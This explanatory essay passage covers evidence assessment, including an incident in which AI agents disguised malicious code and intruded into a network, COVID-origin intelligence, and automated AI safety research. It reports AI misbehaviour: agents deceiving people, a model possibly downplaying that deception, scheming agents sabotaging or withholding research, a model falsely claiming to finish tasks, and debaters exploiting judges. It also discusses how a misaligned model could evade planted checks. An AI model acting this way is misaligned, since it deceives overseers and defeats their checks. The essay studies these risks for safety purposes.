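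GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. One agent had tried to slip malicious code into Hugging Face's software under a harmless description, but GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. A second AI agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too worrying. Wijk and colleagues saw no specific case of the model lying to them, but they could not rule it out. The Code has archived a milder post, apparently by one of the investigators, which says that they had no strong reason to expect sabotage but that such investigations will probably get harder.

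If GPT-5.6 Sol identifies the agent that wrote a message, a reviewer can check by looking for the text in the transcript. The finding that the agents rarely tried to deceive people is much harder to check, because the reviewer would have to search for examples that the model had missed or left out. An investigator could plant known examples of deception in the logs and count how many the model reports. This would measure carelessness well, but a misaligned model might recognise the planted examples, report them all and omit the real ones.

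Hugging Face used a model from a different developer, though it had not planned to. The Stack reports that it first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. GLM 5.2 may make mistakes, but it had no part in the attack. Outside investigators at OpenAI could ask for a second reading by such a model, then read for themselves the transcripts on which the two readings disagree. They would need OpenAI's permission because the transcripts are confidential.

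### When the suspect holds the records

OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine and agreed with them on seven questions. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or how well OpenAI had handled the incident. The agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own network continued after July 13, so the later part fell outside those dates. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the cuts they point out.

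METR took no payment, although OpenAI gave the investigators free use of its models, worth about $400,000. METR also depends on companies continuing to grant it access. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that worry about discouraging other developers from allowing such investigations affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Their admission, which is to their credit, shows how relying on voluntary access can soften a report even when no one hides a fact.

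A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested making this compulsory for serious incidents. METR has asked for less. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

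Compulsory access would help most where the suspect is the only one with the records, as OpenAI was for the weeks before the attack. Investigators could then choose their own dates and ask for the training records. The company could still delete records before they arrived, so a law would also have to require companies to preserve their logs, preferably with a copy that neither their staff nor their agents could alter. The same law could make Anthropic show an inspector its evidence against GTG-1002, though it could not make the Chinese government open its files.

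## The disputed origin of COVID-19

The Chinese government also holds most of the records that might show how the COVID-19 pandemic began. The first known cluster of cases appeared in Wuhan in December 2019. One explanation is that somebody caught the virus, SARS-CoV-2, from an infected animal, for example through the wildlife trade. The other is that research caused the first infection, either in a laboratory or while scientists were collecting samples. Fortune (2025) reports that US intelligence officials say they may never find out which is right.

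### What the agencies concluded

In 2021 the president gave the agencies 90 days to reassess the evidence. ODNI's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* (2021) reports that they agreed that both explanations were plausible, that China had not developed the virus as a weapon, and that Chinese officials probably had not known of it before the outbreak. They disagreed on which explanation was more likely. ODNI (2023) gave their positions as of March 2023 and named some of the agencies. A National Intelligence Council memo of January 17, 2025 updated the list of positions.

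In the table, "laboratory" covers any infection caused by research, including one during sampling.

| Agency | August 2021 | March 2023 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Laboratory, moderate confidence | Laboratory, moderate confidence | Laboratory, moderate confidence |
| Department of Energy | Undecided | Laboratory, low confidence | Laboratory, low confidence |
| CIA | Undecided | Undecided | Laboratory, low confidence |
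| National Intelligence Council | Animal, low confidence | Animal | Animal |
| Four unnamed agencies | Animal, low confidence | Animal | Animal |
| One unnamed agency | Undecided | Undecided | Not published |

The 2021 assessment did not name individual agencies, so the first column relies on later statements and assumes that the same four agencies favoured an animal origin throughout. Some confidence levels come from Hart's *The Lab-Leak Memos*. Hart favours the laboratory explanation, but he quotes passages of the 2025 memo that ODNI uncovered only in November 2026, including one that gives the CIA's confidence as low.

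The campaign group U.S. Right to Know sued for the memo and describes it in *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*. Two agencies had changed their confidence in some judgements "because of new reporting", but ODNI blacked out the agencies' names and the reasons. ODNI's letter accompanying the memo (2026) lists seven other agencies and departments that withheld passages.

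Hart also cites German press reports from March 2025 that Germany's foreign intelligence service had favoured the laboratory explanation since 2020. In June 2025 an advisory group to the World Health Organization leaned towards an animal origin, but noted that China had still not shared the data the group had asked for.

A year later Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, released more files. The page introducing them, ODNI's *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, treats the laboratory origin as a fact and accuses Anthony Fauci, a former senior health official, of manipulating the agencies' assessments. Fauci has denied misleading lawmakers or covering up the virus's origin. *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* (Çebi Demir, 2026) notes that the agencies had still reached no definitive conclusion and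 that nobody had independently verified the files. Anyone who read only ODNI's page would not learn that four agencies and the Council disagreed.

### The evidence for each explanation

One argument for an animal origin is that the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS both reached people from animals. Wuhan's markets sold live raccoon dogs and other mammals that can catch SARS-CoV-2. The first five officially confirmed patients were vendors at one of these markets, the Huanan Seafood Wholesale Market, and about half of the next 40 patients had links to it. Doctors may have found these cases partly because they were looking for them, since Chinese officials included a link to the market in their early definition of a case. Defenders of the animal explanation reply that officials began looking for such links only on December 30, after the earliest patients had fallen ill.

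The case for a laboratory origin starts with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which probably has one of the world's largest collections of bat samples. Its scientists had engineered SARS-like coronaviruses and experimented on such viruses at biosafety level 2, the second lowest of four. In 2018 the institute and American colleagues applied for money to give bat coronaviruses a furin cleavage site, which helps a virus infect human cells. SARS-CoV-2 has such a site, and none of its roughly 1,500 known close relatives does. However, the funder rejected the application, under which the Americans would have done the engineering, and more distant coronaviruses have similar sites naturally.

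Each explanation lacks the discovery that would prove it. Nobody has found an infected animal that could have started the outbreak. The agencies also have no sign that the institute held SARS-CoV-2 or a close ancestor before the outbreak. The institute did have RaTG13, a virus that is 96.2% similar to SARS-CoV-2, but the two differ at more than 1,100 of the roughly 30,000 letters in the genome. The agencies would expect a direct ancestor to differ at fewer than 300.

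Proof of how the pandemic began may no longer exist. Farmers or traders could have slaughtered the infected animals within weeks, and a researcher with a mild infection might never have noticed it. Several staff at the Wuhan Institute of Virology were ill in autumn 2019, but US intelligence agencies think this supports neither explanation because the symptoms also fitted colds and allergies. The institute told World Health Organization investigators that all its staff had tested negative for antibodies, but outsiders cannot check this.

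US agencies were not searching very hard either. According to Hart, the National Intelligence Council listed the main gaps in the evidence in October 2023 and wrote "No specific action planned" for the first two.

### Why they disagreed

During the 2021 review, analysts from across the agencies spent two days on an analysis of competing hypotheses. They found most of their reports consistent with both explanations and judged the rest not credible. An analyst who followed Heuer's advice to delete evidence that fits every hypothesis would have had an almost empty matrix. The exercise was useful in showing how little the evidence helped analysts choose between the explanations, but the agencies still disagreed afterward. A second exercise, in which two teams argued for the rival explanations, didn't resolve the disagreement either.

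ODNI attributes the split largely to how the agencies weighed secret reports against scientific papers, and how they treated the gaps in both. Those who favoured an animal origin stressed that hunters, farmers and traders handle animals far more often than researchers do. Those who favoured a laboratory stressed how risky the research was and that the first recorded clusters were all in Wuhan. Both arguments concern what to expect before looking at any particular report, and such starting assumptions can decide the answer when the evidence is weak. Suppose that two analysts agree that the reports favour a laboratory by a factor of 2. One starts at 4 to 1 in favour of an animal and the other at even odds:

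1/4 × 2 = 1/2, a 33% chance of a laboratory origin

1 × 2 = 2, a 67% chance of a laboratory origin

They now favour different explanations, though neither has misread a report.

### What "low confidence" means

CBS News quotes the CIA as assessing "with low confidence" that a research-related origin is "more likely than a natural origin". "More likely" implies a probability above 50%, but 51% and 80% would both fit. "Low confidence" suggests the evidence is thin or contradictory, so a reader should expect the CIA to change its assessment easily if better evidence turns up. The FBI's moderate confidence doesn't mean it considers a laboratory origin more probable than the CIA does. The CIA also put likelihood and confidence in the same sentence, which Directive 203 forbids.

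An official choosing a policy would learn more from a numerical probability. Good Judgment's superforecasters studied the question and put the chance of an animal origin at 75%, but unlike their other forecasts, this one may never be scored.

### Counting agencies

In January 2025 four agencies favoured an animal origin and three favoured a laboratory origin. Suppose that each agency picks the right explanation 60% of the time, independently of the others. Each vote then multiplies the odds of the explanation it favours by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. Starting from even odds, a majority of one gives an animal origin a 60% chance. If the National Intelligence Council counts as a fifth vote for an animal origin, the chance is about 69%. Both figures should be closer to 50%, because the agencies share much of their evidence. The Energy Department, for example, cannot collect its own intelligence on the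 question and relies on other agencies for it.

The Energy Department and the FBI reached the same conclusion "for different reasons", according to ODNI. This could make their agreement more valuable, since neither simply copied the other. But if their reasons contradict each other, at least one agency is wrong or is right only by luck. The public cannot tell whether the reasons conflict, because they are secret.

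A count of agencies also hides disagreement within them. In 2021, some analysts at the undecided agencies favoured an animal origin, some favoured a laboratory origin, and some thought the two equally likely. U.S. Right to Know's *Defense Intelligence Agency considered lab leak scenario in March 2020* describes an early assessment, circulated among that agency's leaders, which found some of the evidence consistent with an engineered virus. The agency still officially held that the origin was unknown.

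Hart observes that every agency that has publicly changed its mind has moved towards the laboratory. This would be stronger evidence if new information had caused the changes, but the CIA's change did not result from new intelligence. The agency's director, William Burns, asked for a clear determination in the last weeks of the Biden administration, according to KSL's *CIA now says COVID-19 'more likely' to have come from lab*. If the agency's analysts had already leaned 55% towards a laboratory in private, having to choose would have moved the CIA from "undecided" to "laboratory" without changing anybody's opinion. The Council's memo suggests something similar, stating that the CIA had decided "to more precisely define its position". But it also mentions new open-source information and talks with experts, so the analysts may have changed their minds too.

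Politics probably influenced the timing of the announcement more than the judgement itself. The memo recording the CIA's new position predates Donald Trump's inauguration by three days. His CIA director, John Ratcliffe, made that position public two days after taking office.

### A debate for $100,000

Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim to answer disputed questions by applying Bayes' rule with a number for every piece of evidence. Rootclaim concluded that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, and Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on any of its conclusions. Peter Miller, a programmer with no debating experience, accepted. Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, has a long account of what followed.

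Wilf and Miller chose two judges and paid each $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. One, Will van Treuren, has a doctorate from Stanford and a background in bacteriology and immunology. The other, Eric Stansifer, is an applied mathematician who has worked on the mathematics of viruses. The debate had three sessions, on the early cases, the virus's genes and how to combine the evidence. In each, both sides argued for an hour and a half, then spent three hours answering questions. Yuri Deigin, a biotech entrepreneur, replaced Wilf for the session on genes.

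In early 2024 both judges decided for Miller and an animal origin. Each relied mainly on ordinary reasoning and added a calculation. Stansifer wrote 30,000 words before giving his calculation, and doubted that the method was appropriate. Van Treuren used both intuition and calculation, and was relieved that they agreed. He thought Bayesian methods made an argument easier to inspect but no more objective, because intuition still guides the choice of numbers.

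### One number

In Alexander's comparison of the calculations, most of the gap between Wilf and the judges comes from one item, the fact that the first known cases were at the Huanan market. The last column of the table shows each judge's result using Wilf's figure for that item, and Wilf's result using Stansifer's.

| | Weight given to the market cases | Final odds | Final odds after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
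| Wilf | 2 to 1 for an animal | 533 to 1 for a laboratory | 1.9 to 1 for an animal |
| Stansifer | 2,000 to 1 for an animal | 1,302 to 1 for an animal | 1.3 to 1 for an animal |
| Van Treuren | 1,000 to 1 for an animal | 285 to 1 for an animal | 1.8 to 1 for a laboratory |

With the swap, nobody's odds are longer than 2 to 1. The judges also weighed evidence very differently, even though their totals were similar. Van Treuren counted the lack of a suitable ancestor virus in the institute's published lists as 100 to 1 against a laboratory origin, but Stansifer counted it as only 2 to 1.

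Miller's argument about the market was that an outbreak from a laboratory could have surfaced anywhere, and only about 1 in 10,000 people in Wuhan worked there as vendors. Wilf objected that such extreme odds ignore the chance that the argument itself is wrong. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a flaw in it, and that if it is flawed, a laboratory outbreak would have had a 10% chance of surfacing at the market:

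0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0011, or about 1 in 900

A small doubt about the argument makes the coincidence 11 times as likely, just as a 5% chance of copying greatly weakened the evidence from the matching header in the Olympic attack.

Wilf also pointed out that the 1 in 10,000 has to be compared with the chance that an animal outbreak would surface at this market, which he put below 3%. Even Miller's 1 in 10,000 would then favour an animal origin by at most 300 to 1. Wilf thought the chance under a laboratory origin was at least 1%, given the market's crowds and later outbreaks at other seafood markets, which would reduce the factor to 3 or less. He is right to compare the two probabilities, but the 3% depends on how many other places in Wuhan could have exposed people to infected animals, and nobody has a reliable count.

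Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, also argues that the judges treated the two sides' numbers unequally. By his account, he had deliberately avoided extreme odds and Miller had not, so Miller gained when the judges could not settle a point and took something like an average. For example, Wilf could have put the chance of the furin cleavage site evolving naturally at one in a million, but he used a factor of only 20. This is a fair warning about combining numbers from a cautious adviser and a bold one. It is a weaker objection to the verdict, because both judges said that their calculations were secondary.

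The calculations did not bring the sides closer, and Rootclaim ended the debate more confident of a laboratory origin than it began. Six people's estimates, including Alexander's, covered 23 orders of magnitude. Much of that range came from a slide on which Miller multiplied the probabilities of about twenty unlikely steps as if they were independent, and Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* accepts that he did not mean those odds seriously. Even without Miller's estimate, the final odds given by Wilf and Stansifer differ by a factor of almost 700,000. After the debate, Weissman's *Open Letter to Scott Alexander* attacked Alexander's own use of Bayes' rule.

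Alexander suggests that Wilf train five people in the method and see whether they independently reach the same answers. Agreement would show that the method is consistent, but not that its answers are true.

### Can judges replace a check?

The debate tested particular claims well. Wilf cited a Mr Chen, who had no link to the market and apparently fell ill on December 8, before the first vendor did. Miller replied that Chen had gone to hospital that day for dental treatment and caught COVID-19 there on December 16. Wilf answered that Miller's account came from an anonymous interview, and that whoever infected Chen had no known link to the market either. An official who read only one side's report would not have seen the other side's replies.

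But neither debater could produce the records that China has withheld, and nobody can check whether the verdict is right. The verdict also partly reflects the debaters' skill. Wilf conceded in his closing argument that Miller probably knew more about the subject than anyone in the world, and Wilf now wants debates in writing, where memory and quick replies matter less. Organisers could measure how far skill misleads judges by staging some debates on questions whose answers they know but the judges don't.

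The two judges' agreement is also weaker evidence than two independent verdicts would be, because both judges heard the same arguments. Before the debate, Miller thought each had a 20% chance of choosing the laboratory. If their decisions were independent, the chance that both would choose it was 0.2² = 4%, but because they weren't, the true figure was somewhere between 4% and 20%. The superforecasters' 75% isn't independent support for the verdict either, because they listed the debate among the ten sources they found most interesting.

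Both debaters had a strong financial reason to mislead the judges, and each had an opponent who was paid to catch him. This protection could also work against a misaligned adviser if the opponent knows the subject as well as the adviser does and wants to expose its deception. Researchers have proposed debates between AI systems for this reason, but two copies of one system might both withhold the same fact.

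### Deciding without the answer

A government can still prepare for the next pandemic. SARS and MERS came from animals, so safer wildlife markets would be worth having even if COVID-19 came from a laboratory. The institute's weak precautions were dangerous even if they had nothing to do with COVID-19. Suppose that an official estimates the benefit of four measures, after subtracting their costs, in a world where each explanation is true:

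| Measure | Animal origin | Laboratory origin |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter rules for live-animal markets | +7 | +1 |
| Stricter safety rules for virus laboratories | +1 | +7 |
| Faster detection of new outbreaks | +5 | +5 |
| Collecting more bat viruses to find future threats | +5 | −5 |

With these invented figures, the first three measures are worthwhile under both explanations, so she can adopt all three without deciding which is right. Collecting more viruses is worthwhile only if she thinks an animal origin is more likely than not, because sampling might have caused the pandemic.

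The probability matters more if she can afford only one measure. If p is the chance of a laboratory origin, the market rules are worth 7 − 6p on average, the laboratory rules 1 + 6p, and faster detection 5. The market rules are therefore best when p is below one third, faster detection when it is between one third and two thirds, and the laboratory rules when it is higher, so she only needs to know which range p falls in. She would choose the market rules if she used the superforecasters' estimate of 25%, and faster detection if she used the 40% from the count of agencies.

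If she could afford all three measures, she would adopt them whatever the origin, so a misaligned adviser would gain little by lying to her about it. The adviser could lie about the measures' benefits instead, but those depend partly on facts she can check, such as whether a market sells live raccoon dogs and which precautions a laboratory takes with SARS-like viruses, at least in countries that let inspectors in.

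## Safety assessments of AI systems written with AI

A government that does not know how COVID-19 began can adopt measures that help whatever its origin. A company that has built a new AI system has fewer such options, because it must either release the system or hold it back. To decide, it needs an overall safety assessment, which uses many pieces of evidence to judge how likely the system is to be dangerous. AI agents already produce some of that evidence, and a leading proposal for making far more powerful systems safe is to let agents do most of the research.

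*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could produce convincing but badly wrong assessments, even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone. The four authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI.

Under the plan they examine, people first confirm that one generation of agents is not scheming, that is, not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Those agents then help estimate the probability that the next generation isn't scheming either. If the estimate is good enough, the company uses the new agents to assess their successors. Each assessment relies on the ones before it, so uncertainty can build up unnoticed, as it did in the layered judgements about Iraq's weapons.

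Bowkis and colleagues' argument is about advisers that are mistaken. They set aside the danger of misaligned advisers, such as scheming agents.

### Tasks that people judge badly

Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, have clear standards of success. Bowkis and colleagues call a task fuzzy when nobody can fully specify a good answer. A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those that people systematically misjudge, so a second reviewer is likely to repeat the first one's mistake.

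Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, a medium that physicists once thought carried light waves. Most 19th-century physicists accepted it without supporting evidence, and they gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. They could correct the mistake because they could test the idea and try again. A company that wrongly judges an AI system safe may discover the mistake only when the system does serious harm.

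An overall safety assessment includes at least two tasks of this kind. The first is to judge how much indirect evidence reveals about the real system. Nobody can safely give a powerful system the chance to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does, so researchers study substitutes: answers to honesty tests, signals inside the network, or weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. The second task is to combine many such findings into one probability.

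### Why errors survive review

Developers train AI agents partly on human approval, which removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the rest. Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 errors, of which reviewers catch 90. Further training removes 80 of the errors that reviewers catch and none of the others, so the reports now contain 20 errors, of which reviewers catch 10. Errors have fallen by a factor of five, but a manager who counts only the ones reviewers find will think they have fallen by a factor of nine. Review has also become less reliable, because it now catches half of the errors instead of 90%.

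Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would, so reviewers don't look for them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", so the model under test can see what it is being tested for. The amount of research adds to the problem, since people who have far more to read will read faster. If agents invent the measures of safety as well as the studies that use them, a flaw in one measure will affect every study that relies on it. Much later, some arguments may be too difficult for any person to follow.

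The evidence from existing models is mixed. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5, when given impossible coding tasks, falsely claimed to have completed them in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues concede that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but they worry about harder work, where there are no known correct answers to check against.

### How sound studies add up to false assurance

An assessment can be wrong even if the uncertainty reported for each study in it is correct. Suppose a company puts the chance that its new model is scheming at 20% and has ten studies, all with reassuring results. A safe model would always produce a reassuring result, while a scheming one would do so half the time. But all ten studies assume the same theory of how such models behave. The theory has a 10% chance of being false, and if it is, even a scheming model will always look safe.

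Taken alone, each study would reassure the company about a scheming model with a probability of

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

Each study could state this openly. If the company then treats the ten results as independent, it will calculate

1/4 × 0.55¹⁰ ≈ 0.0006, or a 0.06% chance of scheming

But the theory is either true for all ten studies or false for all ten, so the correct calculation is

1/4 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 0.025, or a 2.5% chance

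The risk is about 40 times as high as the company thinks. More studies of the same kind would hardly help, since even a thousand would leave the chance at about 2.4%. One study that tested the theory itself would help more.

In this example the company could find the problem by reading the studies. Bowkis and colleagues expect many connections to be harder to see, because the agents have the same training, the reviewers have the same biases and the researchers use the same methods. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training, every study that assumed it could not do so fails at the same time. Engineers who write safety cases for other technologies have proposed drawing a network of the dependencies between claims, but they can include only the ones they know about. The company also cannot solve the problem by asking an agent to pick the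 few most important studies, since it would then have to trust the agent's choice.

### Starting with research that experiments can check

Carlsmith's April 2025 essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some work, they only check whether a number went up. In ordinary science, they check whether a hypothesis fits the data and predicts something new, or whether a proof is correct, and they have a good record of doing so. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, they can do little more than think about the work, and their record is much weaker.

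A lot of safety research is ordinary science, so Carlsmith would automate that part first. Companies could then use large numbers of automated researchers to find better ways to evaluate the rest, for example by studying how a model's behaviour on easy-to-check tasks carries over to harder ones. He also takes some comfort in other fields having similar problems. Companies that want AI to do biology will have to learn how to evaluate its work, and the same difficulties may slow the research that makes AI more powerful. He admits that the solutions could come too late.

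The disagreement is largely about how much of an assessment experiments can settle. Suppose researchers train 50 models with hidden objectives and 50 without, and an AI agent designs a method that classifies all 100 correctly. Another laboratory can repeat the test without trusting the agent. The result suggests that the method misses fewer than about 6% of hidden objectives of this sort, because a method that missed 6% would have only about a 5% chance of catching all 50 (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). But the company needs to know whether the method works on a more capable model whose hidden objective, if it has one, arose by accident, and nobody has 50 such models with known answers to test it on.

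Carlsmith would accept this, since he thinks conceptual research is the hardest kind to evaluate. His order of work is sensible even if Bowkis and colleagues are right, because it produces methods that outsiders can test. They reply that the checkable part also contains hidden judgements. An agent searching a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviour to look for, and a reviewer who reruns its code will not learn what the agent failed to consider.

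Carlsmith asks for higher standards if the agents might be scheming, because they could then sabotage the research or hold back good ideas. Withheld ideas are especially hard to detect, since a reviewer can find a false claim in a report but not an experiment the agent decided not to suggest.

### What ten similar advisers are worth

A company might ask several AI systems to review the same assessment. How much their agreement is worth depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Suppose that n advisers are each wrong at the same rate e, and that the errors of every pair have a correlation of r. The correlation is 0 if one adviser's mistakes have nothing to do with another's, and 1 if they are always wrong together. Count each wrong answer as 1 and each right answer as 0. The average over all n advisers then has a variance of

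e(1 − e) × [1 + (n − 1)r] ÷ n

For m independent advisers, the variance would be e(1 − e) ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of advisers:

m = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]

Ten advisers with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8, independent advisers. As n grows, m approaches 1/r, so even a million such advisers would be equivalent to no more than two independent ones.

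The formula assumes that all the advisers are equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation. It also measures only how much the average error varies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, warn that the effective number does not predict how often a majority vote will be right.

For a single yes-or-no question, an official can use Goldman's right-hand bracket, which gives the value of a second adviser's agreement. Suppose that two advisers are each right 90% of the time, whichever answer is true, and that their errors have a correlation of 0.5. They are both wrong in

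0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5% of cases

If they were independent, the figure would be 1%. When the first adviser is wrong, the second makes the same mistake 55% of the time (5.5 ÷ 10). When the first is right, the second agrees 95% of the time. The second adviser's agreement therefore multiplies the odds by

0.95 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 1.7

The first adviser's word multiplies the odds by 9. An official who assumed the two advisers were independent would multiply by 9 again, for a combined factor of 81, when the correct factor is about 16.

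### How often language models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how several hundred models answered thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, which covered 71 models and had three wrong answers per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time. By chance, they would have done so a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

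*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with 130 models and a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. The researchers also had nine models mark other models' answers. Each gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like its own, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated a smaller model from its own family above a Llama model that had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions. A company that has one AI system review another's work may therefore get a more positive review than the work deserves.

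Two studies from 2026 apply the formula for the effective number. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Hossain and colleagues asked models which of two responses was better. Their ten "open-weight" judges were really five models, each with two different prompts. (Anyone can download an open-weight model.)

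| Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number | Most that any number of such judges could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Ten open-weight judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Six leading models and five open-weight ones (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 | 5.3 |

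Buying from several leading companies brings less independence than the number of suppliers suggests. Kohli's nine judges were all wrong about 51 of the 1,000 items in the main test, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong about fewer than one. When Kohli's panel was unanimous, it was right 91% of the time. More elaborate ways of counting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Some items were ambiguous, so a few of the "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people did not share.

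Adding weaker models to the panel raised the effective number because they made different mistakes, but the mixed group of eleven was right by majority vote on 91.5% of the examples, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models. An official should probably rely on the three leading models for the answer and use the weaker ones to find cases that deserve a closer look.

The average correlation can also mislead. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues altered the answer key for a fifth of the examples so that most of the new errors came from judges who shared a bias. When at least three-quarters of the judges agreed, they were now right only 79% of the time. Yet the average correlation between votes fell, and by the formula, the ten judges were equivalent to 6.0 independent ones instead of 3.4.

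Correlations between forecasts need care as well. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 forecasting questions, and concluded that the three models behave like "a single oracle with noise". But the error here is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose that two forecasters choose probabilities at random, independently of each other, with a variance of 0.04, and that half the events happen, which gives the outcomes a variance of 0.25. The correlation between their errors would be

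0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.04) ≈ 0.86

So a figure of 0.77 does not show that the models reason alike.

Researchers can estimate these correlations only on questions with known answers, so nobody knows how high the correlation is when the advisers judge whether a new system is scheming. If the advisers are misaligned, it could be far higher than on the questions with known answers.

### AI systems that argue with each other

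A company that struggles to find independent advisers can try using advisers that argue against each other. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, who later co-wrote *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, and colleagues proposed a method called debate, in which two equally capable AI systems defend rival answers before a weaker judge, either a person or another AI system. Researchers have since tested debate on questions whose answers they know. They usually compare it with a setup in which the judge hears only one adviser, assigned to argue for a right or a wrong answer.

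The 2024 results depended on what the judge could see. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters had read a passage that the judge had not. Debate helped weaker judges, and training the debaters to be more persuasive helped further. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested judges who had the same information as the debaters and found a much smaller and less consistent benefit. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes another 2024 test, in which judges agreed more with a single adviser when it was more capable. The adviser was often defending a wrong answer, so more capable advisers made the judges less accurate.

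*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps explain these mixed results. One model proposed an answer to a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. With a critic, three of the five pairs of models scored 7 to 16 points higher on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, while the other two pairs did not improve.

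Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. In the pairs that did not benefit, judges tended to summarise the critic's claims as though they were testimony. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from a single good criticism. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

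Their explanation fits the 2024 results. A quotation from a hidden passage gives the judge a new fact, and a counterexample to a computer program gives her something to test. A critic of a safety assessment can sometimes help in the same way, for example by pointing to a transcript that contradicts the summary. But if two AI systems disagree about whether an experiment on a weak model applies to a much stronger one, the judge may have nothing to check.

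The results for human judges are encouraging but modest. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debates about factual claims on COVID-19 raised judges' accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological topics. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken view. After two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in three short rounds, the share of judges with the right answer rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The share did not improve when judges heard a single adviser.

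People who read these debates were still wrong about two times in five. If a verdict is right 57.6% of the time whichever answer is true, it multiplies the odds by only

0.576 ÷ 0.424 ≈ 1.4

Groups did better, reaching 65.3% with weighted voting. AI judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% in one test, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance. The clearest benefits were for people, which matters because AI judges would be far cheaper for companies to use.

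Researchers have also begun to train models through debate. According to Carro and colleagues, debate training improved models' mathematical reasoning in one 2026 experiment, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In another experiment, debate training made models less likely to cheat the scoring system their trainers used. Both effects could occur in the same system, and a company that looked only at the judge's verdicts might not notice the harmful one.

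Another limitation of debate is that it works best on claims that break down into a chain of steps, where one bad step defeats the conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an overall safety assessment consists of many connected probabilities, which existing forms of debate have no good way to recombine. In the example of the ten studies, a debater could attack each study in turn without finding a mistake. It would have to attack the assumption that the studies are independent.

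### When the adviser is more persuasive than any expert

In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This makes a single AI adviser more dangerous, because a judge who finds it convincing learns little about whether it is right. Such persuasiveness may not be a problem for debate, where the adviser faces an equally persuasive opponent. But arguing for the truth must give a debater some advantage, or two equally skilled debaters will leave the judge no closer to knowing who is right.

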